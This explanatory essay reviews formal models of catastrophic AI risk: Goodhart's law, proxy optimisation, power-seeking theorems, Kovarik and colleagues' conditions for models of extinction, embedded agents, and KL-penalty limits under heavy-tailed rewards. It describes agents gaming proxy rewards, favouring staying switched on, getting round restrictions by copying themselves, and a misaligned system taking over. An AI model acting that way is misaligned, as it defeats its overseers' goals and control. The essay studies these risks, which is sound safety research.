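# Formal models of catastrophic AI risk: can simple models capture how it would arise?

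## What are formal models of AI catastrophe, and why build them?

A formal model of AI catastrophe is a mathematical description of an AI system and its surroundings, exact enough that people can prove or compute claims about it. Researchers build such models to study how an AI system might do catastrophic harm to humanity, most often extinction. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell have voiced concern about harm on that scale, but critics such as the philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, find the leading arguments too weak to support the conclusion. Most of those arguments tell a story in ordinary language, in which a system very skilfully pursues a goal that its designers did not quite intend, and things end badly. A modeller has to state every part of that story in advance, which exposes a gap in the reasoning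 as a step that does not follow.

Theory matters more here than in most of engineering because nobody should test by experiment whether AI causes human extinction unless they are already confident that it does not. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) opens with this point. Indirect evidence has a similar problem, since gathering it typically means building powerful AI, which raises the risk if there is one. Experiments on weak systems are safe, though, and do reveal something about the mechanisms, but the findings may not carry over to much stronger systems. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) justifies its mathematics partly on these grounds. A safety method may look effective in one empirical study and fail under harder conditions, and a clear account of the failure makes that easier to foresee. Kovarik's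 blog series *Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart* gives another reason for formal work, that quite a few people doubt the risk precisely because nobody has described it rigorously.

The paper by Kovarik and colleagues covers only accidents, in which people unintentionally develop or deploy a powerful agent with the wrong goals. Deliberate misuse would need separate models, as would harm that builds up across a society without any single agent at fault.

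### Four mechanisms

Designers can rarely write down what they want, so they give a system something measurable that tends to go with it. For example, people who care about education measure test scores (Neth, *Against Proxy Optimization*), and people who care about health count steps. The measurable stand-in is called a proxy, and a goal that differs from what the designers want is called a misspecified goal. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes how a metric that can improve a system is used so heavily that further optimisation does nothing or does harm. Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about statistical regularities that collapse once someone relies on them for control. In its popular form, the law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Thorstad repeats an extreme illustration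 from Stuart Russell, in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as fast as possible and it induces tumours in every living person to run the trials more quickly. Real cases are milder. One agent, rewarded for keeping down the number of visibly dry tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that some intermediate aims, such as survival and acquiring resources, serve most final goals. A system that stays switched on and has plenty of resources will usually do better at making paint, proving theorems or running a railway than one that is switched off or short of resources. The claim explains how a system with a mundane goal could come into conflict with people. Thorstad points out that the best-known statement of it, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, conflates the claim that such aims are useful to many agents with the claim that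 many agents will therefore pursue them. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank for it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Researchers have tried to make instrumental convergence precise with several theorems about power, meaning the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes.

A feedback loop is a process whose output changes its own later input. The most important loop in arguments about AI is self-improvement, in which a system makes itself more capable, becomes better at improving itself as a result, and so on, perhaps until people cannot control it. Lawfare's *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* disputes this reasoning, arguing that the incentives of a goal-seeking system are more complicated than the classic accounts assume. Even where such a loop exists, capability levels off if each round of improvement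 adds much less than the one before.

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained in and those it encounters in use. It can cause trouble even when the designers rewarded the right thing. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and, in doing so, acquired the goal of collecting keys. In places with many keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, and cut down the forest when it was put in a new environment. Thorstad replies that these systems are very simple, and that training on a wider range of situations leaves less room for such errors. That may well be true of the errors people have seen so far, but it does not show how a system would act in a situation unlike any in its training.

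### A robot with three states

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions that move an agent between them, and rewards. The chance of each next state depends only on the current state and the action. For example, a hypothetical cleaning robot can be in one of three states: at its dock, in a clean room, or in a room where it has knocked over a plant pot. At the dock it can wait, clean carefully or clean fast. Waiting leaves it at the dock. Careful cleaning ends with a clean room nine times in ten and a spilled pot one time in ten, while fast cleaning spills the pot half the time. The run ends after either kind of cleaning.

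The owner cannot measure her satisfaction directly, so she rewards the robot for a proxy, the grams of dirt in its bin. The reward is 0 for the dock, 6 for the clean room and 10 for the spill, because potting soil counts as dirt. Her true utility, a number for how good she considers each outcome, is 0 for the dock, 6 for the clean room and −20 for the spill.

A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each state. This robot has a choice only at the dock, so there are three policies to compare (mixing them at random would not help it). We compare them by expected utility, which is the average utility of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For fast cleaning, the expected value of the proxy is half of 6 plus half of 10, or 8.

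| Policy | Expected proxy | Expected true utility |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 |
| Clean carefully | 6.4 | 3.4 |
| Clean fast | 8 | −7 |

A robot that maximises the proxy cleans fast, and the owner would have been better off leaving it at the dock, even though the robot has not malfunctioned. When a process has many steps, modellers add up the rewards, usually discounting later ones by a factor between 0 and 1, and compare policies in the same way. The ranking of the policies would not change if the owner doubled all her utilities or added 5 to each, so she does not need a true scale of satisfaction with a natural zero. Neth makes this point for a much larger class of models, and it answers a common worry that talk of true utility assumes too much about value.

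In current practice, the proxy is often trained too. With reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers record which of two outputs people prefer and fit a reward function to those choices. The reward function is still a proxy, though a far more detailed one than a dirt meter.

The robot is a simple model in that it has few parts and can be analyzed rigorously, though the mathematics of a simple model can be hard. Kovarik and colleagues want models to be solvable, meaning that an outstanding team of experts could find near-optimal strategies for the goals of interest and prove that they are near-optimal. Small Markov decision processes and some variants of poker are solvable, but the real world is not, and a simulation of it that ran on Newtonian physics would not be either. Complexity here refers to the richness of a model, not to computing time. A model of ten villagers who can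 bargain, lie and build tools is more complex than a grid of a billion identical squares, even though the grid may take a long time to compute. Kovarik and colleagues suspect that any model rich enough to test the argument for extinction would be too complex to solve.

### Possible, implied, predicted

People who cite a formal result about AI risk may have any of three achievements in mind, and mistaking one for another causes much confusion.

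A model can show that an outcome is possible with a single example, such as the robot whose harmless-looking proxy leads to a result worse than inaction. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives a railway example. An agent controls two switches as two trains approach a junction. People value the four possible settings at 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if one turns, and 0 if both turn and crash. The agent assigns the same values except to the crash, which it values at 1.0. It would pass a test that tolerates disagreement on a quarter of the settings, but if it optimises hard, it will crash the trains. Passing such a test therefore does not guarantee safety. Cross and colleagues write that they have shown only that catastrophic proxies exist. Estimating how likely training is to produce one would require a distribution over the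 proxies that training yields, which their model does not include.

A model can also show that an outcome follows from stated assumptions. Suppose only that the robot's meter reads higher for a spill than for a clean room. A robot that maximises the meter reading will then always choose whichever of the two cleaning methods is more likely to spill the pot, whatever the exact numbers. With the utilities given above, the owner is worse off than with an idle robot if the chance of a spill exceeds 6/26, or about 23 per cent. Marklund and colleagues prove a far more general result for very capable agents whose objectives score outcomes and ignore how they come about. Such an agent stays above a safety threshold only if its proxy contains a minimum amount of information about the true reward, and in the settings they have in mind that minimum is prohibitively large. They assume, among other things,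 that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about a very similar one. They acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version in which outcomes fall into groups with equal rewards. A reader who rejects the conclusion has to say which assumption fails, and independence is an obvious candidate.

Predicting what will happen in the real world takes more than a proof. For the robot, somebody would have to measure how often real robots knock over pots, check that the meter counts soil, and find out whether the owner steps in before the end. The theorems about power have the same limit. One shows, roughly, that "most" reward functions favour staying switched on, where "most" means most of the ways to reassign the same rewards among the states. Thorstad objects that this reveals little about what any particular agent will do, because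 the model leaves out the agent's training and its capacity to learn values. He is right about what the theorem can predict, but his objection does not affect its proof.

A model that predicts badly may still be useful. It can misrepresent the world in most respects and still count for or against a particular argument, as long as it includes the things the argument is about. Such a model is informative, and Kovarik and colleagues propose conditions that any informative model of extinction risk must meet.

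### Extinction-level Goodhart's Law

Kovarik and colleagues want to use models to test Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, an extreme variant of Goodhart's law. Its weak version holds that humanity would die out if an AI system pursued "virtually any goal specification" to the extreme. "Virtually" allows exceptions for trivial goals, such as switching off at once, and for a perfect description of human values, if one is ever produced. The version is weak because it concerns only the limit of extreme optimisation. A quantitative version would relate how bad the result is to the goal and the amount of optimisation behind it.

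The railway example shows how much the two versions can differ. Cross and colleagues represent optimising power by a number k. At k = 0 the agent changes nothing, and as k grows without limit all the probability moves to the states that the agent values most. One rule that behaves this way, the Boltzmann optimiser, multiplies the starting probability of each state by e^(kv), where v is the agent's value for that state, and then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If the four settings of the switches start out equally likely, the expected value to humans is 0.50 at k = 0, 0.49 at k = 1, 0.26 at k = 10 and below 0.01 at k = 50. In the limit it is zero. A weak law for railways would give only this limit, but an operator whose system has a k of about 1 needs the values at finite k.

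Neth raises the same difficulty about a well-known theorem on proxies, which describes where optimisation ends up but not how fast it gets there. Under the weak law, some amount of optimisation is fatal for every goal, but that amount might be vastly larger for a carefully specified goal than for a careless one. More optimisation may stop helping well before it leaves people worse off than no optimisation at all, and well before it kills anyone, in which case developers could notice the decline and repair the goal. But these thresholds may also lie close together, as in the cleaning robot example. The robot is worth 3.4 to its owner while it can only clean carefully and −7 once it learns to clean fast, with no stage in between at which she would see her returns begin to fall.

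A person can accept the weak law and still doubt that AI is dangerous. *Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart* paraphrases the law as "if you optimise an imperfectly aligned goal sufficiently hard, you die", and a sceptic can answer that AI systems may never optimise that hard in practice. Developers may also build systems that follow rules or stop when a result is good enough, so that no system pursues a goal to the extreme. Or they may correct the goal fast enough as problems appear. A proof of the weak law would not settle these disagreements, which are about quantities and engineering. Someone might also reject the weak law, on the ground that a great many goals are harmless however hard they are optimised, and still fear the goals that developers are likely to choose.

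## What must a model contain to test an argument for human extinction?

Kovarik and colleagues introduce their method with a made-up example. Alice has built a rocket and is sure that it will land on the Moon. Bob expects it to miss because it is pointing at where the Moon is now, and the Moon will have moved away by the time the rocket arrives. A realistic model of the flight might require differential calculus, which neither of them understands and which may not have been invented yet in their world. But they can test Bob's argument with a crude model if it includes everything the argument relies on: a direction for the rocket, a Moon that changes position, and a flight time.

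Some rough figures show how leaving something out can change a model's answer. The Moon is about 384,000 kilometres away, has a radius of about 1,740 kilometres and moves at roughly one kilometre per second. In a simple model without gravity, the rocket flies in a straight line at constant speed. It hits a stationary Moon at any speed, but always misses a moving Moon if the modeller treats the Moon as a point. If the moving Moon has its real size, the rocket hits only if it arrives within about 1,700 seconds, before the Moon has moved by its own radius. That requires a speed of some 225 kilometres per second, about twenty times the speed needed to escape the Earth, so Bob's argument holds for any rocket that Alice could plausibly build. The model with the point-sized Moon contains all three things on the list, yet it gives the right answer only because Alice's rocket is slow. Kovarik and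 colleagues use the same omission to show that their method can rule out bad models but cannot confirm that a model is good.

The method also tests an argument rather than its conclusion, which could be true even if the argument is wrong. If Bob turned out to be wrong about the Moon's movement, the rocket might still miss because it exploded on the way.

### Four premises and their conditions

For AI, the conclusion is the weak version of Extinction-level Goodhart's Law. Kovarik and colleagues argue for it from four premises and give a reason for each. They consider their argument representative of those by Nick Bostrom, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Toby Ord, though not the only one or the best. A model can test a premise only if the reason for it could apply in that model, so the reasons determine the conditions a model must meet.

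The first premise is that people will not manage to specify their values perfectly. Concepts such as happiness, humans and being alive rest on many layers of abstraction and are hard to define in terms of fundamental physics. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) starts from a similar difficulty and adds that training does not reliably give a system the intended goal, however good the specification. A model can test this premise only if the things people care about are not basic elements of its environment. If an agent has two actions called "help" and "harm", its designer can specify the right goal in one word. The cleaning robot model has the same defect, because "spill" is one of its three states and the owner could have assigned that state a reward of −20.

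Developers might not have to get the goal right at the first attempt, because they can leave an AI system uncertain about its objective or keep updating the specification with human feedback. Kovarik and colleagues see significant promise in such methods but point out that the updating process can become a target. For example, continuous training on human feedback amounts to maximising long-term human approval, which is another proxy.

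According to the second premise, a misspecified goal gives an agent reasons to disrupt its surroundings unless something else constrains it, because it can modify or dismantle almost anything for resources. The model must therefore let the agent do this to virtually any part of the environment. One of the posts in Kovarik's *Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart* suggests that this is rare because designers of AI environments usually include only the outcomes that matter for their own task. A door can be open or closed, for example, but nobody can smash it. Minecraft, a game in which players can break most of the world into blocks and build with them, comes closer. Even there, resources are less useful than in reality, where a machine whose only goal was to sit still for as long as possible would need energy and repairs. A model that let the agent take everything apart but gave it no reason to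 do so would meet the requirement but leave out the premise's claim that the agent has such reasons.

The third premise is that people depend on their bodies and their environment, so enough disruption would kill them. Another part of the premise is that people would object to much smaller disruptions, which could give the agent a reason to get rid of them first. To test this premise, a model must have outcomes that represent human extinction. The boat-racing game Coast Runners has none. A player can crash the boat, which one could interpret as the captain's death, but the rest of humanity is not in the game.

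A modeller can meet this condition too easily, by calling one of the states "extinct". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that a financial collapse, a regional war or even an unprecedented global disaster would not necessarily kill everyone, since people live far apart in very different circumstances and some may adapt. An argument for extinction has to explain why efforts to intervene, survive and adapt would all fail. A model with a single step from "alive" to "extinct" assumes an answer to this most disputed part of the premise. Such a model would also leave out a point from Kovarik's post, that people have shaped the present world to suit themselves, so almost any large change makes it worse for them. In many AI environments, by contrast, a random state is about as good as the initial one.

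If perfect goals are out of reach, people can still try to restrict what the agent does. The fourth premise is that restrictions will by default fail against a sufficiently powerful agent, because the real world offers many ways around them. Kovarik and colleagues require the environment to have at least one of four features:

- other agents, or powerful optimisation processes such as economic pressure, that react flexibly to what the agent does
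- a way for the agent to make copies of itself
- restrictions that are part of the environment, as a lock is part of a building
- dynamics that the agent's designer did not know about

The strategy game Diplomacy has flexible agents if skilled people play it, but the simulated people in The Sims are too rigid to count as flexible. Core War, in which programs fight for control of a virtual computer, allows copying. Thought experiments about an AI that maximises a utility function usually assume that the function exists outside the universe, where nothing can affect it, so the restrictions in these thought experiments are not part of the environment.

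A model with just one of these features could support the fourth premise by showing that restrictions fail in it. It could do little to refute the premise, because if restrictions held in a model without copying, a defender could answer that copying would have made them fail. A model would need all four features to rule out such answers. Even that might not be enough, since Kovarik and colleagues accept that the real world may offer ways around restrictions that their list does not cover.

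### Accuracy and solvability

Two more conditions are not specific to AI. The first, which Kovarik and colleagues label NC0, is that somebody must have designed or chosen the model mainly to describe its subject reasonably accurately. The mathematical model of chess meets this condition when people use it to study the board game, but not when they use it as a metaphor for a war between medieval kingdoms. People also can't switch between these two readings partway through an argument, because the model involves deaths only when it stands for a war, and under that reading it isn't accurate.

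NC0 concerns how people arrived at a model as well as what is in it. Kovarik and colleagues imagine a world like ours, except that nobody can build advanced AI agents. As a model of our world, this would fail NC0 even if such agents were impossible, because we do not know that they are, and a modeller who assumed so would not be trying to get the question right.

The second condition is that the model be formally solvable (FS). The weak law is about what happens when an agent pursues a goal to the extreme, so a proof requires some knowledge of the best strategies for that goal. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that rigorous theoretical arguments are not feasible in a model that fails this condition. Failing it is less serious than failing the others, though, because researchers can still put an agent into the environment and observe what it does, much as engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel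 without solving the equations for the airflow.

The table shows which conditions each of five models meets. The gridworld is a small board where an agent moves between squares, one of which is marked as human extinction. "Minecraft" means a hypothetical model of the Earth built inside the game. Verdicts marked P come from the paper, while the others are based on its definitions and are open to dispute.

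| Model | Human concepts are not basic elements | Agent can dismantle almost anything | Extinction can happen | Restrictions could fail | Attempts accuracy (NC0) | Solvable (FS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | No | No | No | Yes, if the opponent is flexible | As the board game yes, as a war no (P) | No |
| Gridworld | No | No | Yes, by label | No | No | Yes (P) |
| Coast Runners | Partly | No | No (P) | To a limited degree (P) | No | No |
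| Minecraft | Yes (P) | Yes (P) | Yes (P) | No (P) | Probably not | No (P) |
| Perfect simulation of the world | Yes (P) | Yes (P) | Yes (P) | Yes (P) | Yes (P) | No (P) |

The gridworld counts as solvable because, according to the paper, simple Markov decision processes are solvable, and a small gridworld is one. Coast Runners gets partial credit because an agent exploited the game by going round in circles, which its designers had not foreseen. Chess is unsolved, even though its rules fit on a page, because there are so many possible games.

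Kovarik and colleagues use small changes to the perfect simulation to argue that none of their conditions is redundant. If the simulated people care only about the value of a single variable, the simulation fails the condition on human concepts but still meets the ones on dismantling, extinction and restrictions. If it covers only a distant region of the universe without people, human extinction cannot happen in the simulation.

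### Does an informative model have to be complex?

The only solvable model in the table is also among the least informative, and the only model that meets every other condition is as hard to analyse as the world itself. Kovarik and colleagues suspect that this is not a coincidence, because each condition seems to make a model more complex. A model that met all of them might therefore be too complex for anyone to analyse rigorously, whether or not the risk is real. Experiments carry risks of their own, so current scientific methods could fail to detect the danger, if there is one. *Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart* describes this idea as a lower bound on the complexity of informative models. Kovarik came to it partly because the models he could analyse were too simple to show differences between alignment methods.

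Five hand-picked models cannot establish a general pattern. Proving one would require a measure of complexity, a proof that every model meeting the conditions exceeds some level on that measure, and a proof that nobody can solve a model above that level. Kovarik and colleagues offer none of these. They write only that it "seems possible" that a model meeting the conditions must be highly complex. A single solvable model that met all the conditions would refute the conjecture.

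Having to meet several separate conditions doesn't necessarily make a model complex, because a single simple feature can satisfy several of them. In the Game of Life, for example, every cell of an endless grid is either alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. The paper lists the game among the environments where an agent, as a pattern of cells, can copy itself. If certain large patterns stand for people, then people are not basic elements, every part of the world can change, and all the people can disappear. The game's two rules therefore seem to satisfy all four conditions drawn from the argument.

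But this model would not be informative. A pattern that behaved at all like a person would be enormous, so most of the complexity would move from the rules to the starting position, and accuracy would not be a reason to choose this world. The short rules also don't make the model solvable, because no algorithm can tell, for every pair of patterns, whether the first will ever lead to the second. People can still prove a good deal about particular patterns. The example suggests that the obstacle is combining the four conditions with accuracy and solvability, and that the length of a model's description is a poor guide to how hard it is to analyse.

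The solvability condition is also stricter than it needs to be. Hex is a board game in which two players each try to connect their own two sides of the board. Mathematicians can prove that the first player has a winning strategy, although nobody has found one for large boards. The game cannot end in a draw, so one player must have a winning strategy. If it were the second player, the first could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy, because an extra stone never hurts its owner. Both players would then win, which is impossible. The theorems about power likewise establish facts about optimal policies without working out the policies themselves. Kovarik and colleagues therefore go too far when they treat a failure of FS as ruling out rigorous argument. A model too complex to solve might still have a general property that settles the question, as the harmlessness of an extra stone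 does in Hex.

What experts can solve also changes over time. Alice and Bob cannot use an accurate model because they have no calculus, but later generations in their world might be able to. Researchers did not solve two-player limit Texas hold'em, one of the solvable poker variants the paper alludes to, until 2015.

There are other reasons to favour the conjecture. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a model could meet all of them and still lack something essential, as the model with the point-sized Moon did. Likely additions include the usefulness of resources and people's ability to survive a disaster, and each would make the model richer.

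The conditions are based on one particular argument, and the conjecture claims more than its support justifies. Kovarik and colleagues believe that their conditions would also apply to a range of other arguments for extinction, and that some would apply to harm from wider changes in society, but they do not show this. A model could test some arguments for a comparable disaster while meeting far fewer conditions. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a path on which people hand over more and more decisions to AI systems and permanently lose the means to take them back. A model of that path could leave out dismantling and extinction. Even within the original argument, a premise can be true for a different reason. Marklund and colleagues treat outcomes as basic elements, so their model fails the condition on human concepts, but their theorem still shows how specifying values could be prohibitively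 hard because a designer would need to convey the values of so many outcomes.

### Agents inside their environment

Embeddedness, one of the features that let restrictions fail, has its own mathematical literature. An agent is embedded if it is part of the environment it acts on, so events there can change the agent and any restrictions on it. AIXI, the best-known ideal agent, is Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an agent with unlimited computing power. It considers every environment in a very broad class of computable ones, gives more weight to the simpler ones, updates these weights as observations come in, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is not embedded, and *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons from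 outside.

This separation fails if the environment contains a second AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI considers only computable environments but is not itself computable. An environment that contains another AIXI may therefore be uncomputable too, in which case none of the first AIXI's hypotheses is true.

Wyeth and Hutter study joint AIXI, a variant of AIXI that treats its own actions as data to be explained by the same rules as its observations. They analyse its beliefs in one of the simplest possible environments, which always repeats the agent's last action back to it. They prove that for some sequences of actions, the probability joint AIXI gives to the signals it receives falls to zero as the sequence grows, whereas under ordinary AIXI's beliefs it stays above a fixed positive number. If they rescale joint AIXI's beliefs so that the probabilities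 of the next symbol add up to 1, the agent learns to predict any deterministic environment in the class, even if an adversary picks the actions. The negative result also assumes that an adversary picks the actions. Joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence by itself, so Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether it would learn to behave well in reasonable environments.

Researchers can prove theorems about embedded agents, but they do it by leaving out nearly everything else in the extinction argument, including people, extinction and restrictions. The agents also have unlimited computing power. Wyeth and Hutter consider this a serious limitation even of the version they admire most, because it leaves unclear how such an agent would deal with improving itself. One model in their survey fits the suspected trade-off very well. Orseau and Ring proposed a model in which the agent is only a collection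 of bits in the memory of the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter say it seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it makes so few assumptions.

### When extinction is only a label

*Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart* also gives a partly formal definition of the law. No model contains actual people who could die, so the modeller needs an interpretation φ, which assigns a real-world situation φ(ω) to each state ω of the model. The state ω counts as extinction if everyone is dead in φ(ω). A goal ranks the states from worst to best, and it favours extinction if every state at or above some point in the ranking counts as extinction. The weak law holds in the model if the set of goals that favour extinction is large in some reasonable sense.

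The right meaning is not obvious. Counting every possible ranking equally does not work, because the result then depends only on how many states the modeller labels as extinction. Take a gridworld with nine squares, one of them marked as extinction, and suppose that no goal ranks two squares equally. A goal then favours extinction exactly when the marked square comes top, which is true of one ranking in nine. If k of a model's n states count as extinction, the share of rankings that favour it is k/n, so the law holds whenever the modeller has labelled nearly all the states as extinction. A more useful measure would cover only the goals that people could realistically specify.

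Kovarik conjectures that the law is false in any environment simple enough to analyse, except those that make no attempt at accuracy. He reasons that a formal model has to describe its extinction states exactly, so whoever writes the goal can copy that description and attach a huge penalty to it. In the gridworld, this means penalising one square, but nobody has an exact description of extinction in the real world.

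This reasoning assumes that whoever writes the goal knows as much as whoever built the model. A modeller can drop this assumption, for example by having one person design the environment and another, who knows less about it, design the agent. Marklund and colleagues do something similar by limiting how much information the proxy contains about the true reward. Their very capable agent then does badly, even though the model is simple enough for proofs. This counts as an exception to Kovarik's conjecture only if treating outcomes as having independent rewards is a serious attempt to describe what people value, which is doubtful.

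If the conjecture is right, some sceptics are wrong to argue that a real risk of extinction would have shown up in a rigorous model by now, because we would have no such model whether or not the risk was real. Kovarik has these sceptics in mind when he puts advocacy first among the uses he hopes the series will have. But people who fear extinction would gain no evidence either, and they would have to give less weight to toy models in which the catastrophe occurs, because those models meet the conditions no better than reassuring ones do. Proofs that a system is safe would face the same difficulty.

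### Reservations and replies

Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether the law is true, and they deliberately word it loosely. They concede that their argument needs better grounding in philosophy and economics, and that researchers might split the question into parts and study each in a manageable model. Kovarik's post gives this last possibility as one reason he is not fully convinced that informative models must be too complex to analyse.

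In a comment on the online post where Kovarik and colleagues announced the paper, one reader called literal extinction an odd outcome to study because it depends on things that are very hard to reason about, such as whether aliens would pay for emulated human minds. The reader suggested a better than even chance that AI kills more than a billion people. Kovarik replied that the paper's ideas do not depend on the choice of outcome, since they concern the properties a model needs and not whether the arguments succeed. He also objected that humanity could suffer a billion deaths and still control the future, whereas he had in mind a single misaligned system that takes over.

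A second reader argued that the choice does affect the conditions, because whether an AI system that is indifferent to people kills them all depends on its strategic situation. It might spare them, for example, because it expects to meet another AI that would reward it for doing so. On this view, a model without such incentives can't test an argument about literal extinction, just as a model with a stationary Moon can't test Bob's argument. The reader proposed adding a condition on strategic incentives or, preferably, defining extinction more broadly, as an outcome in which people are powerless and an indifferent AI decides what happens to them. The reader seems right about literal extinction, and the extra condition makes the complexity conjecture slightly more plausible, because the model would have to include other powerful agents and what they would reward. With the broader definition,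 the original conditions can stay as they are.

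## What happens when an imperfect measure is optimised hard?

A model of Goodhart's law alone, without people or extinction, is simple enough to solve. In the usual model, every option has a true value G and an error ξ, and the measure is their sum, M = G + ξ. The options could be job candidates, research plans or replies from a chatbot. Someone who sees only M picks an option with a very high M and hopes that its G is high too. How high G is likely to be depends mainly on how often the error takes extreme values.

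If the true value G and the error ξ both follow a standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an option that scores 10 has an expected true value of 5, because two parts with the same distribution each account for half of the score on average. If the error instead follows a Student t distribution with two degrees of freedom, its curve is still bell-shaped and its typical values are about as large, but extreme values are much more common. The same score of 10 then implies an expected true value of only about 0.3.

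| Measured score | Expected goal, normal error | Expected goal, t-distributed error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.03 |

The expected value of the goal always rises with the score if the measure's error is normally distributed, but if the error is t-distributed, it peaks at a score of about 3 and then falls towards 0, the average for an option picked at random.

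This is because extreme values of a normal variable become rare so quickly that two moderately high values are far more likely than one extreme value. When both value and error are normal, a score of 10 is about 70 billion times as likely to come from a value of 5 and an error of 5 as from a value of 0 and an error of 10. With the t-distributed error, an average option with an error of 10 is about 37,000 times as likely as an even split, because errors above 10 occur about once in 200 draws. Nearly all the options with very high scores are therefore ordinary ones with very large errors. The problem gets worse at higher scores because the tail of the t distribution flattens out. An error of 99 is only about 3 per cent more likely than an error of 100, so a score of 100 is only weak evidence that an option is worth 1 rather than 0.

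A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extremes thin out more slowly than any exponential curve, and light-tailed otherwise. The blog post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* also considers a goal with a heavy tail. If both tails are heavy, a very high score consists almost entirely of value or almost entirely of error, and the higher the score, the more likely it is to consist of whichever has the heavier tail.

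### Useless or harmful

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) work through several combinations of tails. They keep only the options that score above a cut-off on the measure M, then track how well M correlates with the goal G among those options as the cut-off rises. They call Goodhart's law weak if further optimisation is useless, and strong if it does harm.

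In their simplest case, G is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential. If the error averages 0.1, the expected value of G rises to about 0.9 as the cut-off increases, then stays there. This is because an exponential error known to exceed some level exceeds it by 0.1 on average, whatever the level. Past a certain point, a stricter cut-off selects for larger errors but leaves the mix of good and bad options unchanged.

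With a power-law error, which has a heavier tail, the expected goal instead rises, then drops sharply, and ends at 0.5, the average for all options. During the drop, M and G are negatively correlated. Suppose the density of the error falls off as x^(−3.5). An error known to exceed x then exceeds it by x/1.5 on average, so the average excess grows with x. With a cut-off of 10, an option worth 0 needs an error of at least 10 to pass, and scores 16.7 on average if it does. An option worth 1 needs an error of only 9, and scores 16 on average if it passes. Among the options that pass, the worse ones therefore tend to have higher scores.

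Correlation can be misleading, though. When goal and error are both normal, the correlation between score and goal among the top scorers also falls to zero as the cut-off rises, although very slowly, while the expected goal keeps increasing. The correlation falls because the top scorers all lie just above the cut-off, and their scores differ too little to predict much about G.

For power-law errors and a bounded goal, El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough rule for when to stop. If M and G have a correlation of 0.9 across all options, selecting anything stricter than the top 49 per cent can backfire. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995. But the limit is very sensitive to the distributions, so knowing only that the error is heavy-tailed is not enough to predict when harm will begin. In an example where the goal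 also follows a power law, harm began only at about the top one in four million, whereas the same rule would give a limit near one in 256.

### Staying close to a reference policy

Developers of language models already try to limit over-optimisation by keeping the trained model close to a reference policy, usually the model before this stage of training. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ P log(P/Q), where P and Q are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference policy give to each output. Training maximises the expected reward minus β times this divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

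Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this penalty can fail if the error is heavy-tailed. For any reward target and any divergence limit, some policy reaches the target within the limit. The policy in the proof produces outputs with extreme errors more often than the reference policy, though still rarely. Suppose that errors under the reference policy follow the t distribution from the table, so that about five in ten trillion outputs have an error above a million. A new policy that raises this rate to one in 100,000 increases the average error by at least 10, but its divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.00016 nats (the unit of divergence when the logarithm is natural). If the errors were standard normal, the same increase would require a divergence of at least 50 nats. The new policy's average reward is much higher, but nearly all its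 outputs are the same as before, so the expected true utility barely changes.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence are more likely to grow together under the usual penalty, which could still lead to good outcomes. Capping the reward would also remove the problem, but it can create another. For example, a trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming ruinous.

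A different penalty may work better. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which increases much more when a rare output becomes many times more likely. In the example above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 5.3 nats, and it stays there even if the policy shifts to still rarer and larger errors. Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that limiting this divergence also limits how far the reward can inflate. In their experiments, which include artificially heavy-tailed rewards and deliberate attacks on the reward model, the proxy and the true reward stayed closer together than with a KL penalty. However, their guarantee covers a family of heavy tails that thin out faster than any power law, so it does not extend to the t distribution in the table.

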